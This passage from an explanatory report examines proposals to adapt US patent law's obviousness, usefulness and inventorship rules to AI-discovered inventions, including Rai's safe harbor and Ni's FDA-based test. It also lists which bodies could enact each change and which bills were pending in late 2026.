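Abbott worries that people can't tell what a machine would find obvious. Perritt thinks they now can, by asking it. But asking a model for its opinion is a much weaker test than regeneration, in which the model is asked to come up with the invention itself. When Perritt had Claude assess an invention, it gave the wrong answer because it relied on a document that was filed after the application and so wasn't prior art. Newer models may avoid that mistake, but they would still be judging an invention they had already seen. Courts could weigh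 evidence from regeneration alongside expert testimony without making it the legal test.

### Reward reliable work

Rai is more concerned with whether anyone has good reason to believe an invention works than with how clever it is. She would raise patent law's low standard for usefulness by requiring applicants to show that an ordinary scientist in the field would find the invention reliable. They could do so with careful reasoning, rigorous tests, an account of sound discovery methods, or a combination of these.

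She would also count a document as prior art against a later applicant only if it gave a specific and scientifically plausible use for what it described. A list of random molecules would then no longer prevent the chemist from getting a patent, but a list of untested suggestions from a good model, all labeled as likely to block the chemist's protein, still might, because that use is specific and fairly plausible.

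Rai would offer applicants protection in return for more disclosure. If an applicant described sound use of AI and enough human involvement, the examiner would record that the right people were named as inventors, and courts could treat that statement as a safe harbor against later challenges. Rai thinks the description could be short. In her view, Insilico's two-page account of its methods, published in 2024, and the laboratory tests in its patent would together meet the higher standard.

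The chemist should do fairly well. She has made her molecule and shown that it blocks the protein, and she could describe the model and how its developers had checked it. She might not need animal tests. Rai hopes that applicants with little money could also cite the public toxicity-prediction models that the FDA is developing. The chemist would be less certain to qualify for the safe harbor, because Rai wouldn't treat someone as an inventor for merely giving a model a generic query.

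Extending the safe harbor to obviousness, as Rai does, is a problem because an invention can be both very reliable and completely obvious. If every chemist's model ranked the same molecule first, and those models were nearly always right, the molecule would easily pass the reliability test, but the public would get nothing in return for the patent. Rai replies that a good account of the research could show people and machines working together in non-obvious ways, and that an applicant's private data and skills can't count against the applicant. Both points may help in a particular case, but neither justifies general protection. The proposal is stronger if the safe harbor covers only inventorship, so that rivals can still argue that the invention was obvious.

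Rai admits that her test would take more of examiners' time, which is already short. She expects the threat of losing in court to make applicants provide better evidence from the start. Her proposed inventorship safe harbor has also become harder to carry out, because it relies on the USPTO's 2024 guidance, which is no longer in force.

### Ask the drug regulator

Ni's long-term proposal is the most radical. For drugs that companies discover with AI, he would replace the obviousness test with "inventive commercial viability", which requires both technical inventiveness and a realistic prospect of reaching patients. The process would work like this:

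1. The company gives the FDA details of its AI model, training data and training process, in exchange for faster review.
2. The FDA assesses the drug's safety and likely effectiveness, and compares the molecule with similar ones in its own database.
3. The company applies for permission to begin human trials, which the FDA reviews within 30 days.
4. The FDA shares selected findings with the USPTO, which decides whether the drug is inventive and viable enough for a patent.

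Ni chose the FDA because companies disclose far more to it than to the patent office, and because it has more scientific expertise. He argues that existing rules already let the FDA share some confidential information with other agencies under a written agreement.

Under Ni's system, the chemist would have to wait for a patent. Her molecule blocks a protein in the laboratory, but it needs much more safety testing before she can ask to begin human trials. If she works at a university or a startup, she may need a patent to raise money for that testing, yet she might not be able to get one until the testing is done. A pending application might reassure some investors, and the FDA is starting to accept computer models in place of some animal tests, which could make this stage cheaper.

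Permission to begin trials is also a poor measure of commercial viability. The FDA's main concern at that stage is the safety and rights of the people in the trial. Ni cites an industry figure that only 12% of drugs entering trials win approval, so most drugs that passed this part of his test would never reach the market.

The bigger difficulty is inventiveness, which Ni still requires. The FDA could say how much a molecule differs from others in its database, but a very different molecule might be easy to find with AI, and a similar one might be hard. To judge inventiveness, the patent office would have to ask what other chemists could have done, which brings back the skilled-person standard. Ni suggests that the office could rely on a clear FDA finding or develop its own benchmarks, but he doesn't specify them.

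A special test for AI-discovered drugs would also raise a treaty problem. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement requires members to offer patents for inventions that are new and useful and involve an inventive step, without discriminating by field of technology. Ni could argue that his test is just another way to measure inventive step, but a country whose drug companies lost patents under the test might disagree.

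### Who could make these changes

| Change | Who could make it in the US |
|---|---|
| Decide as a fact which AI tools were ordinary | Examiners and courts, under present law |
| Treat the skilled person as a team | Examiners and courts, under present law |
| Require every applicant to disclose AI use | Perhaps the USPTO, but Congress could do it more securely |
| Keep dated models | The USPTO, though Congress might have to compel developers to help |
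| Accept regeneration or new secondary considerations as evidence | Courts |
| Use a machine or the best available model as the standard | Congress |
| Raise the standards for usefulness and prior art | Courts, perhaps after USPTO guidance |
| Guarantee a safe harbor for disclosed AI use | Congress, although courts could give an examiner's statement some weight |
| Replace the obviousness test for drugs | Congress |

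Section 103 refers to a "person having ordinary skill", so a US court can decide what such a person uses, but it would struggle to read "person" as a machine or "ordinary" as the best. English courts have more room to adopt Gurgula's proposal because they already have the Genentech decision.

The USPTO can act faster than Congress, but it can't settle these questions, because its guidance doesn't bind the courts. Rai adds that the office has no power to make binding rules on patent validity, and that since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the law. An applicant could follow the office's guidance and still lose the patent in court. Rai still thinks the office should move first, as it did when it raised the standard for patents on gene fragments.

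### What was pending in late 2026

No bill before Congress appears to change the skilled-person standard in response to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024, updated January 2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, says committees in both chambers have shown interest in AI and patents. But the bills that have advanced concern other parts of patent law.

The bipartisan Senate bill closest to any of these proposals is the Interagency Patent Coordination and Improvement Act of 2025, which aims to improve communication between the FDA and the USPTO about drug patents. It would help with the information-sharing Ni wants, but Ni's proposal would still require Congress to replace the obviousness test. An earlier version of the bill did not become law in the previous Congress.

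Other bills aim at drug prices. Edwards (2026) opposed the Medication Affordability and Patent Integrity Act in *Congress Must Not Rewrite Patent Rules Without Evidence*, the day before a Senate committee was due to vote on it in June. On December 1, Schultz (2026) complained about "a stack of bills" on how companies enforce drug patents in *Congress Is Being Asked to Rewrite Drug Patent Law on False Premises*. Both writers oppose the bills, so their articles are better evidence that the bills exist than of what they would do.

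In *America's Technology-Neutral Patent System Is a Competitive Advantage*, former USPTO director Kappos (2026) warned in November that Congress may abandon the principle that patent rights shouldn't depend on the type of technology. He would presumably object to Ni's test on the same principle. A court that decided field by field which AI tools were ordinary would respect that principle, because it would apply one rule to different facts.

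Congress has also considered which kinds of invention can receive patents. *Tillis Signals Willingness to Tweak PERA Amid Gene Patenting Concerns* (McDermott, 2026) reports on a July Senate hearing about a bill on that subject. The bill could affect patents on genes and software, but an eligible invention would still have to be non-obvious. In a November 6 speech, former acting USPTO head Stewart urged Congress to set lasting rules on eligibility, challenges to patents, and remedies, but did not list the skilled-person standard (*IP at a Crossroads*, Stewart, 2026).

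The USPTO doesn't appear to have proposed a rule on ordinary skill since its 2024 request for comments. Its *Artificial intelligence resources* page refers applicants to the November 2025 guidance on inventorship. In Congress, any bill that hasn't become law by January 3, 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced.
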